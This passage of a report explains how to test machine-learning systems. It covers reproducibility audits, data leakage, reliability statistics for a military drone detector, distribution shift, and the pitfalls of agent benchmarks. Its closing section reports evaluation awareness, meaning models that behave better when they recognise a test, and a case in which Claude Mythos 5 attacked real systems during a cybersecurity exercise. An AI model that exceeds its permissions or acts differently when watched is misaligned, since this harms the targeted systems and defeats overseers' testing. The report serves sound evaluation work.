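Two other studies examined what authors provide, without running any code. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) searched the code repositories linked from 2024 papers at three leading conferences (1,008 from ICML, 898 from ICLR and 1,568 from NeurIPS) for files that indicate good practice. Their paper, *Position*, argues for stricter software engineering in research. At ICML, 95 percent of repositories had a README, the file that introduces a project, but only about half had a licence. The shares with each of the two standard files for listing required software added up to 39.2 percent. Few repositories at any of the conferences had automated tests. A file's presence doesn't prove that it works, and some authors list their requirements elsewhere, so these figures describe authors' habits and can't be turned into a success rate.

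*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined research on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. It took a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. Two reviewers scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reader could identify and obtain the data. The scores ranged from 0.04 to a perfect 1, with a median of 0.52. Only 19 papers linked to their code. Of the 67 papers that contained any links, 24 had at least one that no longer worked.

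The audit also counted 427 "issues", and only one paper had none. The total overstates the problem because the nine kinds of issue include minor ones, such as keeping a paper behind a paywall. More seriously, 24 papers did not test their models on data kept out of training, and the reviewers could not tell whether another seven had. The models in those papers may be good, but the papers contain no sound evidence of it.

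### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data, so the test no longer measures performance on new cases. This can happen even when a team keeps test data aside.

Imagine that a team cuts 100 frames, one second apart, from each of ten drone flights. Neighbouring frames show the same trucks on the same road from nearly the same angle. The team shuffles all 1,000 frames, trains the detector on 800 and tests it on 200. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent of test frames have a near-copy in the training set. Say the detector finds 95 percent of trucks in scenes it has practically seen before and 70 percent in new ones. Treating the remaining 4 percent of frames as new, its test score will be

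0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 70% = 94%

On the next flight, the model will find 70 percent. The team could have learned this by assigning whole flights to training or testing before extracting frames. If all ten flights covered the same village, the team should also have held out footage of another village. Leakage can also happen when a team makes flipped copies of its images before dividing them into training and test sets, or uses the test images to adjust the score threshold.

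Anyone who reruns this team's code will get 94 percent again, although the claim that the detector finds 94 percent of trucks is false.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan argue, according to a summary by Destefanis and colleagues, that leakage leads researchers to overstate their results. Once researchers correct for leakage and similar errors, complex models often do no better than simple ones such as logistic regression. Outsiders can check for leakage only if they know which examples were used for training and which for testing. Olszewski and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the repositories they examined used a fixed split.

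Leakage is one of several mistakes that a successful rerun does not reveal. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the same four security conferences and found at least three such pitfalls in every one. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory conditions, unsuitable measures of performance or unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, but all had been accepted by selective conferences.

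### Picking the best seed

Because a training run's score depends partly on its seed, an author who tries several seeds and reports the best score is reporting some luck. Take a new detector that is no better than the old one. Both find 90 percent of trucks on average, and the scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of n runs will on average be

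90 + cₙ × 1 percent

where cₙ is 0 for one run, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. An author who compares the best of ten runs of the new detector with one run of the old will therefore, on average, report a gain of 1.5 points that doesn't exist. Fixing the seed, as Wolter and Veeramacheneni advise, only makes the lucky result repeatable. A fair comparison trains both detectors the same number of times and uses the averages.

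Readers can rarely tell how many seeds an author tried, but they can check whether a paper reports any spread. In an audit by Destefanis and colleagues, only 32 of the 83 papers for which spread was relevant reported it. Authors can also select favourable significance tests, just as they can select favourable seeds. Of the 46 papers in the audit that used significance tests, 18 did not correct for running multiple tests, and the median number of tests was 24. With 24 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent.

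The random division of the data can affect results as much as the random seed. Olszewski and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retested 12 published recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) over several divisions of the data. Simpler models beat 11 of them.

### Which remedies have raised success rates

Conference organisers have mostly relied on checklists, on which authors state whether they have supplied code, data, settings and so on. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to look for seven such items in 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13 to 69 percent, but the rise began before the checklists. At NeurIPS, which introduced the first checklist in 2019, the share rose by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after. The share of NeurIPS papers describing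 their hardware, however, rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 after. Checklists may work best for information that authors already know and can write in a sentence. NeurIPS also asks for files listing the required software, but Wolter and Veeramacheneni found these files no more often there than at the other two conferences they studied.

All these figures measure what authors report. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), which analyses checklist answers at language-processing conferences, comes slightly closer to measuring whether results can be reproduced. Reviewers scored submissions that promised open code 8 percent higher for reproducibility, but these scores were opinions, and the reviewers may not have run any code.

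The evidence on released code is mixed. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. They did not rerun any papers to get this. They took two success rates from an earlier study by Gundersen and colleagues, 86 percent for papers with both code and data and 33 percent for papers with data alone, and multiplied them by the share of papers in each group. For 2024 the sum is

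0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The 86 percent comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33 percent from five in fifteen. With only seven attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 49 and 97 percent. Replacing the 86 percent with the 20 percent that Olszewski and colleagues measured would lower the estimate for 2024 to about 22 percent. That figure would be too pessimistic, given their one-hour limit and different field, but it shows how much the estimate depends on those seven papers.

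*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) reports, however, that Raff found no significant relationship between the release of a paper's code and his success in reproducing the paper. His result is consistent with that of Gundersen and colleagues, because Raff never used the code. His result suggests that authors who release code don't describe their methods any better than those who keep it private.

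A container packs a program together with the libraries it needs, so that it will run on another machine. Moulton and colleagues recommend containers but did not test whether one would have solved their problems. It would have helped with the outdated Python version, but not with the memory or graphics card problems. Olszewski and colleagues noticed that programs which worked immediately often came with a container or a set-up script, but those programs may also have had more careful authors. Containers also cannot preserve anything outside the machine. FICS's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an account of related work at the University of Florida, mentions a study of website cookies in which 14.9 percent of the original web addresses no longer worked.

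Among ways to raise success rates, artifact review has the strongest case. At some conferences, a committee of volunteers tries to run the authors' code and awards badges if it works. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the availability of code after these committees were introduced in 2020 (p = 0.068). This was a weak test, because they compared all four conferences before and after that year, and only one of them, USENIX Security, had a committee during the period. At USENIX Security, reviewed code worked more often than unreviewed code, but there were too few papers for a statistical test. Authors also chose whether to take part, so those with working code may have been more willing to submit it.

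A badge can also go out of date. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to use 97 sets of research materials that had earned the badge for reproduced results, and succeeded with 43 (44 percent). Some materials had disappeared or lacked key parts, while others needed equipment that is hard to get or failed to run within an hour. The success rate is more than double the 20 percent for unselected code in the earlier study, though the two teams used different papers and tests of success.

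Language models may reduce the work of review. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, built an agent that could set up 28 percent of the programs that human checkers had managed to run. They also point out that review committees concentrate on rerunning code and often miss flaws in the method. For example, a committee that reran the drone detector with frames from the same flights in both the training and test sets would get 94 percent and award the badge despite that flaw.

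## Testing a model built for one task

Testing the detector on footage from new flights would have exposed the flaw that the review committee missed. The right choice of flights depends on what the detector is for, so testing starts with a written requirement.

### Turning a requirement into a test

A testable requirement states the conditions of use, the errors that matter and how often the user can tolerate them. "The detector must find military trucks" is too vague to test. A testable version might say that over farmland, in daylight and from 100 to 300 metres up, the system must mark at least 90 percent of military trucks and at most 1 percent of civilian vehicles. The requirement must also define what counts as one case. A truck may appear in a hundred frames as the drone passes, and the operator may need to see it marked in only a few, so it makes more sense to count trucks than frames.

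Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) lists missing requirements and a lack of representative test data among the problems that lead to failures on missions. Once there is a requirement, the tester lists the conditions the drone will meet, estimates how common each is, and picks test flights at random from each condition in those proportions. A team that uses whatever footage it already has may test the model only in good weather and over a familiar training ground.

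The tester also needs a measure that suits the mission. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure when targets are rare. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is right 99.99999 percent of the time but useless. Recall, the share of real targets that the system marks, and precision, the share of its marks that are real targets, are more informative. Lowering the score threshold normally raises recall and lowers precision. The popular F1 score gives the two equal weight, but the Department of Defense points out that they aren't equally important in most real missions. If a commander uses the detector to choose a safe road for a convoy, missing a tank is far worse than taking an unnecessary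 second look.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the requirement allows failure in at most 1 percent of cases, and the testers see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want enough trials that a system at the limit would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is at most p takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials without a failure, rounded up. That is 299 trials for p = 0.01 and 2,995 for p = 0.001, or 99.9 percent reliability. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. The exact formula is common in manufacturing, where Quality Digest calls it the success run theorem.

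Even a system that fails in only 0.1 percent of cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, has just a 74 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can plan a longer test that allows up to one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, and get the same assurance of 99 percent reliability. But they have to choose the plan in advance. If they extend the test whenever a failure spoils it, the 5 percent limit no longer holds. Nor does it hold if developers keep submitting new versions until one passes, a problem that also affects repeated significance tests. If ten unrelated versions each fail in exactly 1 percent of cases, the chance that at least one passes the 299-trial test is 40 percent.

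The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Trucks on the same flight share the same light, road and camera angle, so the detector may find all of them or none. A standard correction for n trucks, with m on each flight, is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r measures how closely successes and failures on a flight go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all the same). With 300 trucks from ten flights and r = 0.5, the effective number is about 19, and a clean test shows only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. A clean test can't reveal r, which has to come from earlier tests that did include failures. It usually pays to fly over more places instead of labelling more trucks from the same flight.

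The trials must also represent the conditions of use. Three thousand daylight trials without a failure do not show that the detector works at night. An enemy who is trying to fool the detector chooses the cases it must handle, so the trials can no longer be assumed to represent them.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector can meet a requirement that looks strict and still produce mostly false alerts. For example, a drone might see 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets, and its detector might find 90 percent of the targets.

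| | 1% of other vehicles marked | 5% of other vehicles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Targets marked | 90 | 90 |
| Other vehicles marked | 99 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 15% |

If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are targets, a detector that wrongly marks 5 percent of the other 9,900 produces 495 false alerts, far more than the 100 correct alerts it could produce at best. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because this detector is about 95 percent accurate, while one that never marks anything is 99 percent accurate.

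Developers often test on collections with a much higher share of targets than the field contains. In a test on 100 targets and 100 other vehicles, the detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would mark 90 targets and 5 other vehicles, so 95 percent of its alerts would be right. On the real road, only 15 percent would be right. Testers can avoid overestimating precision by measuring recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculating precision for the share of targets they expect in the field.

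Hospitals have had the same problem with models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested one such model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 percent of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 percent of the stays with sepsis and gave no alert in 87.6 percent of the others, but only 14.5 percent of its alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for every true one.

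### When the field differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Let p(x) describe how often each kind of image x occurs, and p(y|x) the chance that label y is right for that image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift:

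- In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a model trained on daytime pictures runs at night.
- In a label shift, p(y) changes but each class looks the same as before. If most of the tanks leave the area, the remaining ones still look like tanks, but a larger share of alerts will be false.
- In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes. If the enemy starts to move troops in white civilian vans, the same picture of a van may now need a different label.

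Even a change of dataset can cause a large loss of accuracy. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three models to classify scenes in one set of aerial images and tested them on two others, using only classes the sets had in common. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent to 84.4 on one of the new sets. The largest model's accuracy fell less, from 98.8 to 91.5. The sets differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of geography from that of the camera.

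A well-documented failure outside the lab comes from breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google model on live cases at 12 London sites in 2023, without using its answers in anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to set the model's threshold for flagging women for further examination. In the first weeks, the model flagged 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. Both of the model's rates were above the researchers' targets, so they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

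The model still ranked cases as well as before. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, was 0.98 in both the old data and the new. Only the threshold was wrong for the new data. A vehicle detector could fail in the same way after a change of camera, and a test that reported only its AUC would not reveal the problem.

### Checking each condition

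Testers need separate figures for each type of camera and each kind of scene. In the older data that Kelly and colleagues studied, the model flagged 6.3 percent of 77,840 cases from one scanner and 10.9 percent of 4,692 cases from its newer replacement. The combined rate is about 6.6 percent, which obscures the problem with the newer scanner.

Estimating a separate failure rate for each condition requires many more trials. If 30 of the 299 clean trials took place at night, they show only that the failure rate at night is below about 10 percent. Three heights, four seasons, two kinds of light and three cameras make 72 combinations, and 299 trials of each would take 21,528. Few teams can run that many, so most have to decide which conditions are common or dangerous enough to test fully.

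Metamorphic tests stretch the budget because they need no labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should not change the answer, or should change it predictably. If T rotates an overhead picture by 90 degrees, the detector f should satisfy

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

If a tester rotates a picture, the detector's boxes should rotate with it. When they don't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If 60 of 1,000 pictures fail this check, at least 60 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. Passing doesn't show that an answer is right, because a detector that never marks anything always passes. The tester must also choose changes that don't alter which objects are in the picture, because heavy blurring may erase a truck.

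It is useful to compare a model's performance on the altered images with that of people. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes an experiment in which Verboom and colleagues added noise, blur and contrast faults to 80 mammograms, then compared two commercial models with 13 expert radiologists. The levels of degradation included the worst that radiologists would still accept. The faults affected the models more than the radiologists, so people who judge by eye whether an image is good enough for a detector may accept images that are too poor for it.

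A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among boxes with scores near 0.8, about 80 percent should contain what the label claims. Testers check this by grouping boxes by score and counting the correct ones in each group. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an extreme case from a test that Air Force Times dates to 2021. An experimental program performed well with a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. With another sensor, pointed almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its stated confidence was 90 percent. The figures are a general's rough estimates, but a gap that large would mislead an operator who trusted the scores.

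A label shift alone can badly distort calibration. Suppose half the vehicles in the test data are targets, and 90 percent of the vehicles that score 0.9 are targets, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one vehicle in 100 is a target in use, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and only about 8 percent of the vehicles that score 0.9 are targets. Engineers can correct the scores with the same calculation if they know the new share of targets.

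### Testing again after a change

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to check whether anything got worse. Because retraining can alter any output, the team should compare the versions case by case. If the old detector found 900 of 1,000 trucks and the new one finds 910, the new version may have gained 50 trucks and lost 40. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. The 40 lost trucks may be more informative. If 30 of them were in snow, the new version has a problem that the team would miss by comparing only the totals.

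Breast-screening researchers can test a model built for one task at a scale that few military teams could match. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, 2026) compares two versions of one commercial model on the same 117,709 examinations.

The team should add every failure from the field to the regression set, starting with the tractor. But the developers will gradually tune the model to these cases, so an independent team should also keep a sealed set of images for final tests.

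A regression test is also needed when something outside the model changes. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a software upgrade to mammography equipment that tripled the share of women a commercial model flagged. Resetting the threshold reduced the share from 47.7 percent to 13.0 percent. New camera firmware on a drone could have a similar effect on a detector whose weights haven't changed.

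### Monitoring in use

Testing continues after deployment, but the true answers are often missing. For example, a drone unit may never learn what was under a tarpaulin. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that teams commonly watch for changes in the inputs because labels in use are often late or absent.

Almansour and Tonguz used aerial images to test monitors that compare a window of recent images with a reference set and monitors that score each image separately. Most of the single-image methods took less than a millisecond per image, but they separated familiar images from shifted ones poorly, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. At settings that classified 95 percent of one kind correctly, they misclassified at least 83 percent of the other. Window methods generally worked better, especially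 with 64 images instead of 16, but they have to wait for the window to fill. Their scores measure only how often they raised an alarm on windows of shifted images, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 100 percent.

A change in the data may not affect the model's performance. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the observed change in older data with known labels and measuring the model's performance on that data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead of the shift itself. People are also poor at guessing which changes matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a switch to a more sensitive blood test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift, while a change in how often doctors at another hospital ordered a different test did cause one.

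The number of alerts is the easiest thing to monitor, and sometimes staff notice a change first. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Within weeks, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent, and the total number of alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. But the study did not measure the model's accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Similarly, a sudden rise in tank detections could mean that the detector is failing or that more tanks have arrived.

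To tell these apart, people have to check a random sample of frames, including frames without any boxes. Measuring missed targets this way takes a lot of work. If one vehicle in 100 is a target, a random sample has to contain about 10,000 vehicles to include 100 targets. Checkers can save work by concentrating on boxes just below the threshold and correcting for the uneven sampling, but they still need some random frames to catch targets that the detector scored near zero. These checks also need the same kind of log as replaying a decision. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to raise the need for this log during design, since no single mission may need it.

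### The model, the system and the operator

A system with a good detector can still perform badly, for example if a radio link compresses the video until small trucks blur, or if the display lags. In a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend testing the model both alone and inside the full system, and checking that the results agree. In their rating scheme, a model that performs differently once integrated is a sign of high risk.

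Smith and colleagues want a team independent of the developers to test the model, so that its members need not fear for their careers or working relationships. The team would inspect the training and test data, compare them with data from the place of use, review the code and, if possible, retrain the model. It would report results for important subgroups and list whatever it could not assess. Smith and colleagues consider the training and test data critical for judging performance, and they count a refusal to provide data as high risk. A buyer who receives only the finished detector can measure how it performs on new flights, but can't easily tell which conditions its builders left out of the data. The paper reports no trial of this procedure, so it offers no evidence about how many faults such a team would find.

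The operator changes the error rates again. In the example with 10,000 vehicles and a detector with 1 percent false alarms, if the operator accepts 90 percent of the correct alerts and rejects 80 percent of the false ones, 81 targets and about 20 other vehicles remain. Precision rises from 48 to 80 percent, and recall falls from 90 to 81 percent. These operator figures are invented, and real ones depend on workload, training and trust. An operator who has seen hundreds of false alerts may start to dismiss the true ones.

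Only a trial with real operators can measure how much a model helps them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with a model and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women when they used it. But the radiologists chose when to use the model, so differences between the two groups of cases could explain part of the gain.

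Testing the whole system can also reveal extra work elsewhere. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with their model, the number of ordinary human readings fell by 46 percent, but the number of cases sent to an arbitration panel rose by 60 percent. A vehicle detector could likewise save analysts from watching video but overload the officer who settles doubtful cases.

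### Conditions too rare to sample

Sceptics can object that testers can't sample the most dangerous conditions. If smoke and snow occur together for one vehicle in 10,000, the drone has to encounter about three million vehicles for testers to collect 299 such cases.

Testers can stage some rare conditions. They can drive their own trucks through snow, light smoke pots and collect 299 trials in a few weeks. They then weight the failure rate pₖ in each condition by wₖ, the share of real cases that occur in it:

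overall failure rate = Σ wₖ pₖ

This works for conditions that the testers can think of and recreate, but not for enemy vehicles they have never photographed or for a burning city.

Simulation extends the range of test conditions further. A simulator can vary the smoke, height and sun angle one at a time to find where detection suddenly fails. The Department of Defense guidebook quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to simulate thousands of cases and then test the real system to confirm that the results match at the extremes.

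But a million clean runs prove only that the detector rarely fails in the simulator. A model may rely on details of texture or noise that people never notice and that the simulator's makers left out. To separate the two sources of error, match real scenes with simulated copies:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

Here δ is the share of cases in which the detector fails on the real scene but succeeds on its copy. Only real tests can measure δ. If 299 matched pairs contain no such case, δ could still be as high as 1 percent, so no number of simulated runs can support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability. The guidebook adds that testers cannot validate a simulation in regions where they have no live data and the system may behave erratically. Many of the rare conditions that made simulation attractive fall in such regions. A faithful simulation is also expensive because it has to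 run the system's actual software in real time with realistic sensor inputs.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the detector misses simulated trucks when the sun is low, testers can check for the same fault with real trucks at dusk. For conditions that testers can neither stage nor simulate credibly, the requirements should either prohibit use of the detector or specify another source of information. Height, time of day and temperature are easy to measure in flight, so ordinary code can warn the operator when the drone leaves the tested range.

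## Testing general-purpose models and agents

Testers can describe the range in which they have checked the detector by height, time of day and temperature, but they have no comparable way to describe the range of a general-purpose model. Suppose headquarters takes the language model that summarises the detector's log and gives it tools for looking up maps, searching old reports and requesting a second flight over a doubtful vehicle. It is now an agent, a model that takes actions over many steps. One officer may ask it to list the trucks on a road, and another may ask whether the trucks are retreating. Testers can't write a requirement for every question staff will ask, or draw a random sample of those questions in advance.

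The answers are also harder to mark. A tester can check whether a box covers a truck, but two good summaries may not share a single sentence. A person, a second model or a checking program has to judge each one, and any of these can be wrong. Suppliers release new models every few months, sometimes before testers have finished with the old one. Developers also train these models on much of the public Internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. An outside tester usually can't search the training data for this kind of data leakage.

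Headquarters can still test one use properly. It could require each summary to mention every vehicle scored above 0.60 and no vehicle missing from the log, then check a few hundred summaries in the same way as the detector's boxes. This would show very little about how the agent handles the question about a retreat. Buyers who want a broader view use benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models, but benchmark scores depend on much more than the model.

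### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a model each task, controls what it can remember and which tools it can use, and scores the result. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's flagship model on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

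| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting made a difference of up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. The headline score of 99.9 percent is the best of six, so a little of it may be luck.

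OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. After engineers turned on settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations, it scored 38.3 percent and produced only a sixth as much text. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

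Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain. Comparisons with people also need care, because people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 percent on the public set.

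ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as the fair way to compare developers, while OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores those settings produce, but its argument is sound for anyone choosing a product. A buyer should test the agent in the harness it will run in. An army's harness may differ from both, since a model on an isolated military server might not have the supplier's memory features.

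### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to open-source Python programs. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the repair, and passes if its new code satisfies tests that it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks that an older model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

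About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left hardly any room for genuine improvement. OpenAI audited only tasks that the older model often failed, so its count would also miss tests elsewhere in the benchmark that let wrong answers pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. To look for memorised answers, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2 and competitors' models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.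 The tests show that the models had been exposed to some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

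Some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict, but others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of a model's 80.3 percent score must come from broken ones. Lucky guesses, weak tests and remembered answers could all have contributed. A tester who reads only the failures will miss this problem, so checking a sample of the passes by hand is also worthwhile.

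An unpublished test is the best protection against memorised answers. Headquarters could build one from its own old logs, but if the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives the questions during the first test. The contract would have to prohibit the supplier from training on them.

### What to publish with a score

A score is useful to other people only if they know how the testers obtained it.

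| Item | What to fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version or the hash of its weights, and the date of the test |
| Prompts | All instructions, including hidden ones, and any statement of what is off limits |
| Harness and tools | The code, what the model remembers between steps, its tools and its network access |
| Attempts | The number of tries per task, and whether the score counts the first, the best or the average |
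| Grader | The tests or marking instructions, the version of any judge model, and how often it agrees with people |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, and limits on text, time and money for each task |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks, the margin of error and the result of every task |

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the harness can. If a model solves a task 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83 percent. The higher figure is appropriate when the user can easily tell which attempt worked, for example by running a program's tests. Staff at headquarters cannot pick out a correct summary from five without reading the log, so the 30 percent figure is the relevant one for an officer.

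If testers publish the tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or not. Testers can instead publish everything else in the table, release a few sample tasks and let an auditor inspect the rest in private.

### The margin of error on 80.9 percent

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80.9 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the tasks are a random sample of similar repairs, the standard error is

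√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.809 × 0.191/500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 3.4 points, so the model's true success rate on such repairs could plausibly be from 77.5 to 84.3 percent.

Six months earlier, the best score was 74.9 percent. If the two models had taken separate tests of 500 tasks, the margin on the gain of 6 points would be 5.1 points, and the true gain could be as small as 1 point. But they took the same test, so a task-by-task comparison is more precise. If b is the number of tasks that only the new model solved and c the number that only the old one solved, the margin on the gain is

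1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model that scores 6 points higher than another solves 30 more tasks. If it solves 40 tasks that the other model fails, and fails 10 that the other solves, the 95% margin of error on the gain is 2.7 points. If those counts are 90 and 60, the gain is the same but the margin is 4.8 points. Readers can calculate this margin only if both developers publish their results for every task.

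The real uncertainty is larger than the calculated margin because the tasks come from at most 12 software projects, and repairs to the same program resemble each other. The formula also does not account for the 82 faulty tasks, which could shift the score by up to 16 points. Adding more tasks of the same quality would narrow the calculated margin without fixing the faults.

### When a model recognises a test

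All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases in which a model detects that it is in an evaluation. Imagine an agent that exceeds its permissions in 10 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure

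0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

which is less than a fifth of the rate in real use.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise, which its developer, Anthropic, later simulated. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of the simulated runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would attack a real target. But Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was a simulation when it attacked real systems in the original exercise.

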